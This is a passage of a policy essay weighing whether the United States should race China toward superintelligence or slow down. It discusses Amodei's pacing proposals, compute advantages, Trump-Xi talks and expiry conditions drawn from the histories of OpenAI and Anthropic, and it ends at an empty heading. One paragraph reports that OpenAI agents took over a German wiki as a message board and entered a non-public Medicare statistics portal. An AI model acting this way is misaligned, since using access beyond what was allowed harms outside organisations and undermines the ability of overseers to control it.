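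The United States could promise not to use superintelligence to threaten China's survival, but Patell and Guest explain why China might not believe it. A government that meant to break the promise would make it anyway, because it would gain so much by waiting until it was strong enough. A sincere government might be tempted to break the promise once it had the power, or might lose an election to one that would. Having a private company control the AI would not reassure China much, since Chinese military researchers have already treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power.

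China would have a reason to attack if it believed, even wrongly, that a decisive advantage was possible. That does not show it would attack, because a government that cares most about survival must also fear American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman answer that such a government might prefer the risk of a limited war to the certainty of subordination. They also cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly turned to military conflict, although players have much less to lose than real governments.

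Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that destroying another country's AI programme might be impossible. A nuclear power also seems unlikely to go to war over an apparently harmless data centre. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a war is already possible for other reasons. An attack seems unlikely today but would become more likely if China could see American AI rapidly improving itself.

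The danger comes from the size of the expected lead as well as from racing. A democracy that reached an overwhelming lead slowly and carefully would also frighten its rivals, but it would have more time to reassure them. Patell and Guest point out that even a moderately believable promise could be enough to prevent a war if China doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, doubts that the United States will get one, or expects to catch up later.

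Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Under their plan, states would be ready to sabotage any project that came too close to superintelligence, so nobody would try to build it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that this deserves study but could go badly wrong. If data centres became too secure to hack, states could sabotage them only with missiles, and a government might fire them because it had misunderstood what a rival was doing. Better algorithms would also eventually let developers work without huge data centres, so the threat might prevent a race only temporarily.

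*Against racing to AGI* is more optimistic about cooperation, such as agreed safety tests and joint research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that one country can begin alone by giving away its safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because those devices did not make Soviet weapons more powerful, whereas a better way of controlling AI might make it more useful to an army. But a proponent of racing who fears that China will be careless has a strong reason to share at least the methods with little military benefit.

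### The case for a comfortable lead

Defenders of racing can argue that a near tie is the most dangerous position, because any precaution might let the other side win. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this argument. In its model, if everyone knows everyone's capability and enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance. Gan likewise finds that a lead gives the leader time to respond if the follower breaks an agreement, because the follower first has to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, a leader facing enough danger will sometimes pause while safety research or its competitor catches up.

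This is a good argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for racing to get it. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can be careful without losing its lead because it is more capable. A team that gets ahead by dropping precautions has given up the safety that its lead was meant to provide. A country can also lead because it has better chips or guards its research well, and neither requires it to take less care.

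Speeding up may not lengthen the lead much either. In the earlier example of a follower that copies half its progress, doubling the leader's speed lengthened its lead, and so the time it could safely pause, by two months. But it also brought the leader's own system forward by twelve months, which left that much less time to prepare. Racing would look better if China copied less, because the lead would then grow faster.

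*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that Aschenbrenner also assumes too much about what happens next. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then persuade or force China to accept safety rules without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead for it, and the paper finds little sign that the Trump administration does. A late pause may not be enough anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI that is already too capable to be safe remains dangerous throughout a pause.

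A comfortable lead can also make war more likely, because a country that is far behind and losing ground has a reason to attack. The same lead can make accidents less likely, since countries that are nearly tied each have a reason to neglect safety. There may be a size of lead that avoids both dangers, but nobody knows what it is, and the two governments would probably measure the lead differently.

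### Evidence that would separate the two views

If a comfortable lead makes developers careful, they should delay their models longer when competitors fall behind than when competitors catch up. The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 fit this prediction, but a better test would be to track many such delays. If American companies shortened their safety tests after Kimi K3 appeared in July, that would support the claim that close competition is dangerous. If the length of their delays depended instead on the progress of other American companies, a bigger lead over China would do little to make them careful.

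China's reaction to American progress would be just as informative. If Beijing moved large numbers of chips to DeepSeek soon after the United States sped up, critics would have good evidence that racing provokes China. If Chinese spending followed the same path whether American companies sped up or slowed down, proponents could more reasonably treat China's behaviour as fixed.

Premise 3 would be stronger if the American lead kept growing as AI took over more of the research, and weaker if Chinese companies kept matching American models within months despite having far fewer chips. Researchers could directly test how much a short lead matters by simulating a cyberwar in which the attackers have a new model and the defenders have one six months older. If the defenders usually held out, a six-month lead would be unlikely to decide a real conflict.

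The chance of a first strike is much harder to measure, because the clearest evidence would be an attack. Chinese military researchers already worry that American AI could help find their country's nuclear missiles. It would be more alarming if they began writing about American data centres as targets.

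## How much speed the argument justifies

Even if all six premises are true, the lesser-evil argument supports only as much speed as a democracy needs to stay ahead of its rival. Any further speed adds danger without preventing a defeat, so a government or company that wants to go faster needs another reason.

### Spending a lead

Suppose one country could build advanced AI in two years and its rival would need two years and nine months. The leading country could delay by up to nine months without falling behind. If it spent six months testing its models and protecting them from theft, it would still finish three months ahead.

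A democracy with a nine-month lead can use those months only once, and afterwards it has to move as fast as its rival. It should also keep part of the lead in reserve, because nobody can measure a lead exactly. A country that thinks it is nine months ahead but is really five months ahead would fall behind if it delayed for six.

How much of a lead a country needs to keep depends on its goal. Finishing at about the same time as a rival may be enough to stop that rival from dominating the world. A government that wanted to disarm its rival by force would need a much longer lead, and therefore more speed, but it would also have to justify the attack.

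Competition with other American companies may give a company a commercial reason to go faster than this, but that reason has nothing to do with China.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said some people opposed American AI laws because China would jump ahead, and he called their argument "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he thought the United States could slow down and still stay ahead. He called this pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible but not stopping.

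OpenAI's runaway agents were one of Amodei's reasons. The other was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

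His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

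Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, describes the later steps in more detail. For the second, Amodei prefers capability "checkpoints" to limits on training compute, which he thinks companies could get around more easily. For example, a model that could break out of the usual closed test environments would need certified alignment before release. For the third, he considers four possible agreements with Beijing. He thinks a ban on using AI to make biological weapons is feasible, but a global body to test models before release would be hard to give any power. In his view, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s, is only just possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

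According to Bauschard, Amodei also says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", so he accepts the case for staying ahead. Unlike Bessent, he treats it as a limit on slowing down rather than a reason to go as fast as possible.

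The extra year or two he wants is longer than the lead he would use up to get it, since Chinese models are roughly half a year behind. Slowing down by a year would be safe under his rule only if export controls first widened the gap, if China slowed down too, or if China's progress depended on America's.

The rule also needs a definition of the lead, since the country with the best models may not be the one that uses AI most widely. Bauschard suggests looking for a difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to attack weapons systems in ways the defender can neither detect nor stop. This is a better test than a general index of model quality, but it would be harder to apply because governments keep their best cyberweapons secret.

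In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is currently winning the commercial race. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve their current ranking. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it isn't evidence that the present pace is safe.

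### What Anthropic has slowed so far

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Three concern risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and the other two would directly affect speed. One would let the government block companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match. The other would impose a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors.

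Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment.

Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, but they probably slow AI development very little. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development. If a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout, it would postpone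 the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

All of these delays are shorter than the American lead, so Amodei's own rule allows much more slowing than Anthropic has done. Competition from OpenAI and Google presumably keeps Anthropic from slowing more on its own, and a law would remove that obstacle.

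Lifland would instead have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States could use for that work.

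On 6 December Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chance of that "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He and Lifland both want an agreement, but disagree about whether the United States should stop before it has one. Lifland has the stronger argument about a short pause. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, points out that a slowdown of about a month would not risk losing the lead, so the United States could slow down for that long while it found out whether China was willing to talk. A pause with no end date would be much riskier.

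### Slowing a rival that copies

The nine-month example assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on what the leader does. The AI Futures Project argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

The earlier example of a follower that gets half its progress from copying shows how much this could matter. The leader is six months ahead and needs two years to reach some dangerous system. The table gives the months each side takes to get there if the rival copies and if it does all its own research.

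| Leader's speed | Leader arrives | Rival that copies arrives | Rival that copies nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 | 30 | 30 |
| A quarter slower | 32 | about 36 | 30 |
| Half as fast | 48 | about 48 | 30 |

If the rival copies the leader, slowing down by a quarter gives everyone eight more months to prepare and shortens the lead by less than two months. Slowing to half speed gives everyone two more years but uses up nearly all of the lead. If the rival copies nothing, the leader loses the race even with the smaller slowdown. Whether Amodei can get the extra year or two he wants may therefore depend less on the size of the lead than on how much of China's progress comes from copying.

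The better American companies are at preventing distillation and theft, the less a slowdown at home would slow China. Good security would still help, because it would lengthen the American lead and make it safer to give up some of that lead by slowing down.

The AI Futures Project says the US government could impose a slowdown today with almost no preparation, and offers four ways to do it. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A milder rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for anything else. The government could instead bar companies from using their newest models for AI research until perhaps nine months after training. The group prefers a limit on the total risk each company may create,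 but outside assessors would first have to learn to measure that risk.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve, which lets opponents misrepresent what its supporters want. He considers a complete halt a blunder because the country might have to restart from a worse position. He thinks choosing the speed is better, and he expects the government to try it soon, with a badly designed rule if nobody has prepared a good one.

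### Whether compute makes slowing affordable

Besides its six-month lead, the United States has far more computing capacity than China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the advantage at about nine to one and argues that it is what makes slowing down feasible. Parrack assumes the safety case for slowing down and asks only whether doing so would endanger American security.

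The leading American laboratory has about three and a half times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two sides' models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with less than a third of the compute it would otherwise use for research. If it used twice as much research compute as the Chinese laboratory, it would still pull ahead and have more than two-fifths of that compute left for safety and security.

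If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would also have seventeen times as much left to run AI in its economy and armed forces (8.5 units against 0.5). If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would still be fifteen to one. Parrack suggests that the United States could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. The extra defenders would help with tasks that many copies can share, such as searching software for flaws, but would help much less if a single better model could find an attack that none of the defenders understood.

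Parrack also thinks slowing down might cause no delay. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Its agents took over a German software wiki as a message board and got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. These setbacks show that haste can waste time, but not that a slower pace would have been quicker overall, and OpenAI is still among the leaders.

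American research at nearly twice China's speed should steadily widen the American lead, but copying has probably prevented this. Parrack agrees that the lead is largely illusory if China can reach the frontier overnight through distillation or theft, and recommends using the time gained by pacing to secure the laboratories.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

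Pooling its compute would help China, but perhaps not enough. If four American companies had equal shares of their country's compute, each would still have more than twice as much as all of China. A large Chinese project would also take chips away from the factories and services that Beijing says it cares about, and American satellites and intelligence agencies would have some chance of detecting it.

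A failure of export controls would be much more serious. If the leading Chinese laboratory tripled its compute and the American one stood still, the American compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and the American laboratory would lose nearly all of its extra research speed. A government that slowed its own companies while selling advanced chips to China would lose more of its lead than if it did only one of these. It would have some warning, though, because China would have to receive and install the chips before using them.

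The remaining worry is that the Americans might overestimate their lead and discover too late that China had passed them. A company that slows down by switching chips from research to serving customers can switch them back within days, whereas a company that cancelled its data centres could not recover for years. Even the ability to switch back quickly might not be enough if China made a secret breakthrough and nobody noticed it in time.

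### A lead that nobody could regain

Many opponents of pacing think catching up would be impossible. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, contrasts AI with the nuclear arms race, where he argues the United States could have closed a Soviet lead in missiles by building more. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, who says AI can keep improving so fast that a country that has fallen behind can never catch up. Brose wants the United States to be "as careful about it as humanly possible", but says "we cannot slow down".

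The best argument against giving up part of a lead is that AI self-improvement could make leads grow by themselves, which would make a mistake permanent. But this supports being ahead when self-improvement takes off, which doesn't require maximum speed at every moment before then. If leads grow by themselves, the United States' existing lead should grow too. And if China can keep up by copying despite its worse models, being behind is not yet hopeless.

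China's shortage of compute would slow a Chinese breakaway, but how much depends on the speed of self-improvement. Suppose better software makes AI three times as efficient each year. China would then need software two years ahead of America's to make up for having one-ninth of America's compute. If self-improving AI made those two years of progress in two months, a two-month lead would be enough. Parrack's argument is therefore strong while AI advances at roughly its present rate, and weakest if self-improvement is rapid, which is the situation Brose fears.

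That is a reason to keep more of the lead in reserve as self-improvement gets closer, and to slow down self-improvement itself, since people are most likely to lose control at that stage. Brose demands both the greatest possible care and no loss of speed, which is impossible if careful testing takes time.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (UnHerd), argues that pacing would make it harder to win the AI race, either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the free, downloadable models on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks the plan would suppress American downloadable models, because inspectors and recalls make little sense for a model that anyone can copy and change. China already leads in this area, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months.

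Leavy has a point about influence in developing countries, but it gives little support to racing. China leads in downloadable models because its companies give good ones away, and a faster American race to build closed models would not change that. The United States could also exempt weaker models from Amodei's checkpoints, since the one he gives as an example would apply only to a model that can break out of a test environment. The most dangerous models would face the strictest limits, but releasing those for download would give them to China too.

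Amodei replies to such objections that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. They agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also began a regular dialogue on AI but did not resolve their countries' competition over technology, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) explains. Neither government announced a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI.

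An incident channel could keep governments from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack, and the new working groups give officials somewhere to discuss harder questions. But the channel would not let either side slow down safely, because it does not tell a government how fast the other is going. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) says that methods for verifying promises to slow down are still at an early stage. Singer doubts that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown is permanent, and thinks it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic danger in their own models.

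Beijing would also need terms it could accept. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), written with Simon Goldstein, Salib argues that China will not sign an agreement that puts it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China's AI development to get a deal in which both countries slow down. In AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the historian Hal Brands likewise insists on Chinese restraint in return for American restraint.

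Salib's point rules out some agreements that look fair. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed, the American lead will grow to a year, because China will need twice as long to cover the same distance. A shared ceiling would suit China better. Both countries would agree not to build AI above a certain level until they could show it was safe, so the United States would wait at that level while China caught up.

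Someone who only wants to prevent a Chinese victory could accept this agreement, as long as inspectors could tell whether China had exceeded the ceiling. The United States would no longer be months ahead, but it would still have more compute, so it could restart faster if China broke the agreement.

Salib would bargain with measures that slow China's AI development, and chip controls are the obvious such measure. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the two governments talk. China has less reason to sign an agreement if Washington refuses to give up the controls, but giving them up would remove some of the compute advantage that would protect the US if China later cheated.

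## When the justification expires, and how its reasons shift

A lesser-evil argument justifies a dangerous act only because the act prevents something substantially worse, so the justification expires when the worse outcome stops being likely or the act stops preventing it. Walzer thought Britain's excuse for bombing German cities expired once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. Similarly, an agreement that inspectors could verify would leave democracies with little reason to race, because the threat they were racing against would be gone.

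An expiry condition is a fact or event that would end a justification. Anyone who races because of a rival already has such conditions, since every premise of the argument could turn out to be false. Writing them down adds no obligation, but makes it harder to keep racing for a different reason without admitting it.

### The four parts of a usable condition

"We will stop racing if China does" is too vague to use. A usable condition specifies what fact would end the justification, what evidence would establish that fact, who would judge the evidence, and what would then stop. The Manhattan Project had at most the first of these. Many of its scientists thought the bomb was for deterring or beating Germany, but nobody had settled how much evidence would be enough, Groves judged the evidence even though he ran the project, and nobody had said that work would stop.

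Evidence is the hardest part, because it is nearly impossible to prove that a rival is not doing something in secret. A government could reverse the burden of proof, for example by allowing extra speed for six months at a time and requiring fresh evidence about the rival for each extension. Legislatures do something similar with sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The approach would not be foolproof, since Congress has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers with sunset clauses.

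Whoever judges whether the justification has expired should not gain from continuing the race. Karpf doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies could do this without a government mandate. Bank supervisors have the law and the threat of fines behind them. He thinks an evaluator who worked at Anthropic's offices for a fifth of what the employee at the next desk earned would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Government judges would have a different weakness, because the government may want the race too.

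In most cases, only the extra speed stops when the justification expires. A country whose rival has given up could still develop AI at a safe pace and keep the ability to speed up again.

Publishing exact conditions might help a rival fake the evidence. A government could avoid this by giving the figures to a legislative committee in confidence, as it does with intelligence, and publishing the rest.

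### Draft conditions for racing

The premises of the argument suggest five conditions.

| What would end the justification | Evidence | Who could judge | What then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is not racing | Where it sends its chips, money and best researchers | Analysts whose budgets do not depend on the answer | Speed beyond a safe pace |
| The lead is large and secure | Private tests of both sides' models, chip counts, security audits | A government testing centre | Extra speed, for as long as the lead lasts |
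| A verifiable agreement is available | A serious offer and the rival's reply | Legislators who can read the negotiating record | Work above the agreed limit |
| Loss of control becomes too likely | Safety tests, incidents, failed attempts at control | Evaluators whom the companies cannot dismiss | Training of more capable models |
| The democracy stops being one | A cancelled election, or a president who defies the highest court | Courts, and observers in other countries | Supplying that government with advanced AI |

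In December 2026 none of these conditions is clearly met, though the first is partly met, since Chinese companies are pursuing general AI but their government does not appear to be running a crash programme. Proponents should therefore say whether they are racing against the Chinese government or against companies such as DeepSeek. If they mean the government, the first condition is fairly close to being met, but a sudden transfer of chips to one laboratory would show that this had changed.

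The United States has a large lead over China in compute but not in models, and its lead is not secure while Chinese companies can copy American work. Proponents of racing also need to say how large a lead would be enough, because without a number a government can always call its lead too small. One possible answer is the time needed to test and secure the next generation of models, though proponents would have to be able to estimate that time to know when to stop racing.

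No verifiable agreement is available yet. Washington and Beijing have an incident channel and a regular dialogue but no limits on development. If the justification expires only when such an agreement becomes available, a government could extend it indefinitely by never making an offer. It would be better for the justification to lapse if the government has not made a serious offer within, say, a year.

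The simplest version of the fourth condition would end racing when a loss of control became more likely than a rival's victory. For most people that would be too late, because they think extinction is much worse than a Chinese lead. For someone who values a rival-led future half as much as a democratic one, racing only breaks even if each percentage point of added catastrophe risk lowers the rival's chance of winning by about two points. Estimates of the danger differ widely and safety tests might miss it, so nobody can say whether racing already fails this standard, and it could start to fail without anyone noticing.

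The United States is still a democracy, though a weaker one than it was two years ago. V-Dem's yearly ratings are too slow to serve as a warning, because if a president seized power in January, the ratings would not show it until the following spring. A cancelled election would be obvious at once. A president who gained sole control of the most capable AI would be almost as alarming, and might not need to cancel an election to stay in power.

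### Why people miss the moment

Conditions often come true gradually. Anthropic learned this from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework from September 2023 that required stricter safeguards once a model passed certain levels of capability. In a post explaining the policy's latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says these levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests cannot show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but someone who wanted to keep going could have used the same ambiguity as a reason to delay them.

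Sunk costs, the money that stopping would not recover, give people another reason to continue. They should not affect the decision, though an existing data centre does make continuing cheaper. In practice they do affect it, because somebody has to explain the spending. Officials feared an investigation of the atomic bomb project for this reason. Careers have a similar effect, since most of the people best able to judge whether AI is too dangerous earn their living by building it. Secrecy can also prevent people who would act on the expiry of the justification from learning about it.

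A company's commercial interest grows as it succeeds. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Two months earlier, Karpf had granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but observed that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Investors do not always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was holding back its next model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a few weeks' delay costs shareholders very little, and their reaction to it is almost no evidence of how they would respond to an indefinite stop.

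New rivals can also replace old ones, so a company with many competitors may always have one to race. According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon said when he resigned from Anthropic that the company and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

### Would the new reason have justified starting?

People can honestly change their reasons as they learn more. One useful test is whether the new reason would justify starting the work today, given everything now known, if it had not already begun. If so, the person may have found a better reason, but if it convinces only people who have already built the laboratory and hired the staff, it is probably an excuse.

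Only some of the reasons that scientists gave for staying at Los Alamos after Germany dropped out could also have been reasons to start a bomb project. Ending the war with Japan sooner could have been one. Oppenheimer argued that the work should continue so that the founders of the United Nations would know about the bomb, but nobody would have started a bomb project for that purpose.

The test is too strict because it rules out some valid reasons to continue. A surgeon who discovers halfway through an operation that it was unnecessary still has to close the wound, and an AI company with a dangerous model still has to guard it. These reasons justify finishing safely, but they do not support training a more dangerous model.

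The test is also easy to pass insincerely, because a good reason may not be the speaker's real one. It helps to look at several changes together. If each new reason permits a little more than the last, and none requires the speaker to give anything up, it is fair to suspect that the reasons are insincere.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI began with a lesser-evil argument in which the feared rival was an American company. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the email.

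In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* also reproduces, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology so that it belonged to the world. A later email in that collection gives the mission as "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. So OpenAI's founders meant from the beginning to be first, and the nonprofit was their answer to anyone who asked why they would be better than Google.

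OpenAI's founders feared their rival's character as well as its size. Google owned DeepMind, a laboratory led by Demis Hassabis. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Tom's Hardware. The following year, when the founders argued over who would control OpenAI, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk of Musk's own concern "that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Sutskever said the others shared that concern, and he objected to a structure that could let Musk become a dictator himself.

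OpenAI also found that it needed far more money. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Fortune (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors, while Musk was writing that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. When Musk later sued, OpenAI published these emails to show that he had supported raising money on that scale.

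The need for money partly passes the test. The cost of frontier AI was a real discovery, and someone who thought it vital to beat Google in 2015 could reasonably have accepted a for-profit company to cover it. But money is only a means, so the need for it is no stronger a reason than the original one, which was to beat Google. That reason mostly no longer applies, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all build leading models and, partly thanks to OpenAI, no single laboratory looks likely to rule the world.

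By July 2024 Altman was citing a different rival, and in the *Washington Post* he presented the future of AI as a choice between a democratic vision and an authoritarian one. This reason could pass the test, since someone might found a company today to keep democracies ahead, provided the six premises hold. But it is a new justification and needs its own evidence, because the case against Google doesn't support it.

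OpenAI's 2018 charter included something close to an expiry condition. OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as the trigger. It left OpenAI to judge which projects were careful enough, and OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the promise.

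### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy contained a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level of danger before it had adequate protections. This commitment applied whether or not competitors paused too. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

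Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the promise in February. The new policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The accompanying post adds that the tests had been ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness, and that the strongest protections might be impossible for one company. It cites a RAND report finding that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says it chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose.

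The post does not mention China. Its argument applies to any careless developer, including an American one, so it would still hold if every Chinese laboratory closed.

The argument about careless competitors would have justified founding Anthropic, and it resembles Amodei's stated reasons for doing so. But it was already obvious to everyone in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause regardless. Only the slowness of governments, the poor tests and the difficulty of the higher protections were closer to being new discoveries. The policy says that the situation Anthropic fears, a lone pause while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". A critic can say that Anthropic gave up its promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. Its defenders can answer that withdrawing the promise early was more honest than breaking it in a crisis.

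Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky argued for the change. Karnofsky thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers public goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments, so this may be an honest disagreement with the people who made them. The change also shows that a company's promise offers little protection once other people are in charge of keeping it.

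An appendix to the new policy contains two narrower promises to delay. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise applies only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant. Second, if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay if necessary to match them.

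These come closer to usable expiry conditions than most of what AI companies have published. They specify a fact, a standard of evidence and a consequence, but Anthropic judges whether the conditions are met. They also don't cover the most worrying case, a careless competitor close behind. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It has promised no delay without that information, so uncertainty favours continuing, as it did for Groves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

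### "We would stop"

In November 2026 Amodei made a broader promise. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

He did not say what evidence would change the company's mind, or who would decide. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay about Anthropic, had already raised the question of how the company would ever decide to halt. The condition also depends on a belief, and a company can keep a belief by not looking hard for evidence against it. "Possible" is also a low standard, because it may be possible to build AI safely over twenty years but very unlikely at the speed that competition allows. A more useful promise would be to stop if Anthropic could not show that its next model was likely to be safe at its actual pace of development.

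The promise is hard to reconcile with the February policy's argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The two are consistent only if Amodei means that *nobody* could build AI safely, in which case a careful company would gain nothing by staying in the race. If careful developers might succeed where careless ones would fail, the February argument implies that the company should continue, however bad the odds.

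Amodei's hope of setting an example on safety, which he calls the "Race to the Top", does not depend on China. It was among the reasons for founding Anthropic, so it was not added later. However, he says in a footnote that the example still has some effect when the company setting it is not in the lead. It is therefore a stronger argument for having a careful company among the leaders than for being first.

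Anthropic has acted on its concern somewhat to its own disadvantage. Besides delaying training, it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company that was only making excuses would be unlikely to do that. The pause would be stronger evidence of sincerity if Anthropic had said in advance what would trigger and end it.

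### The critics' case

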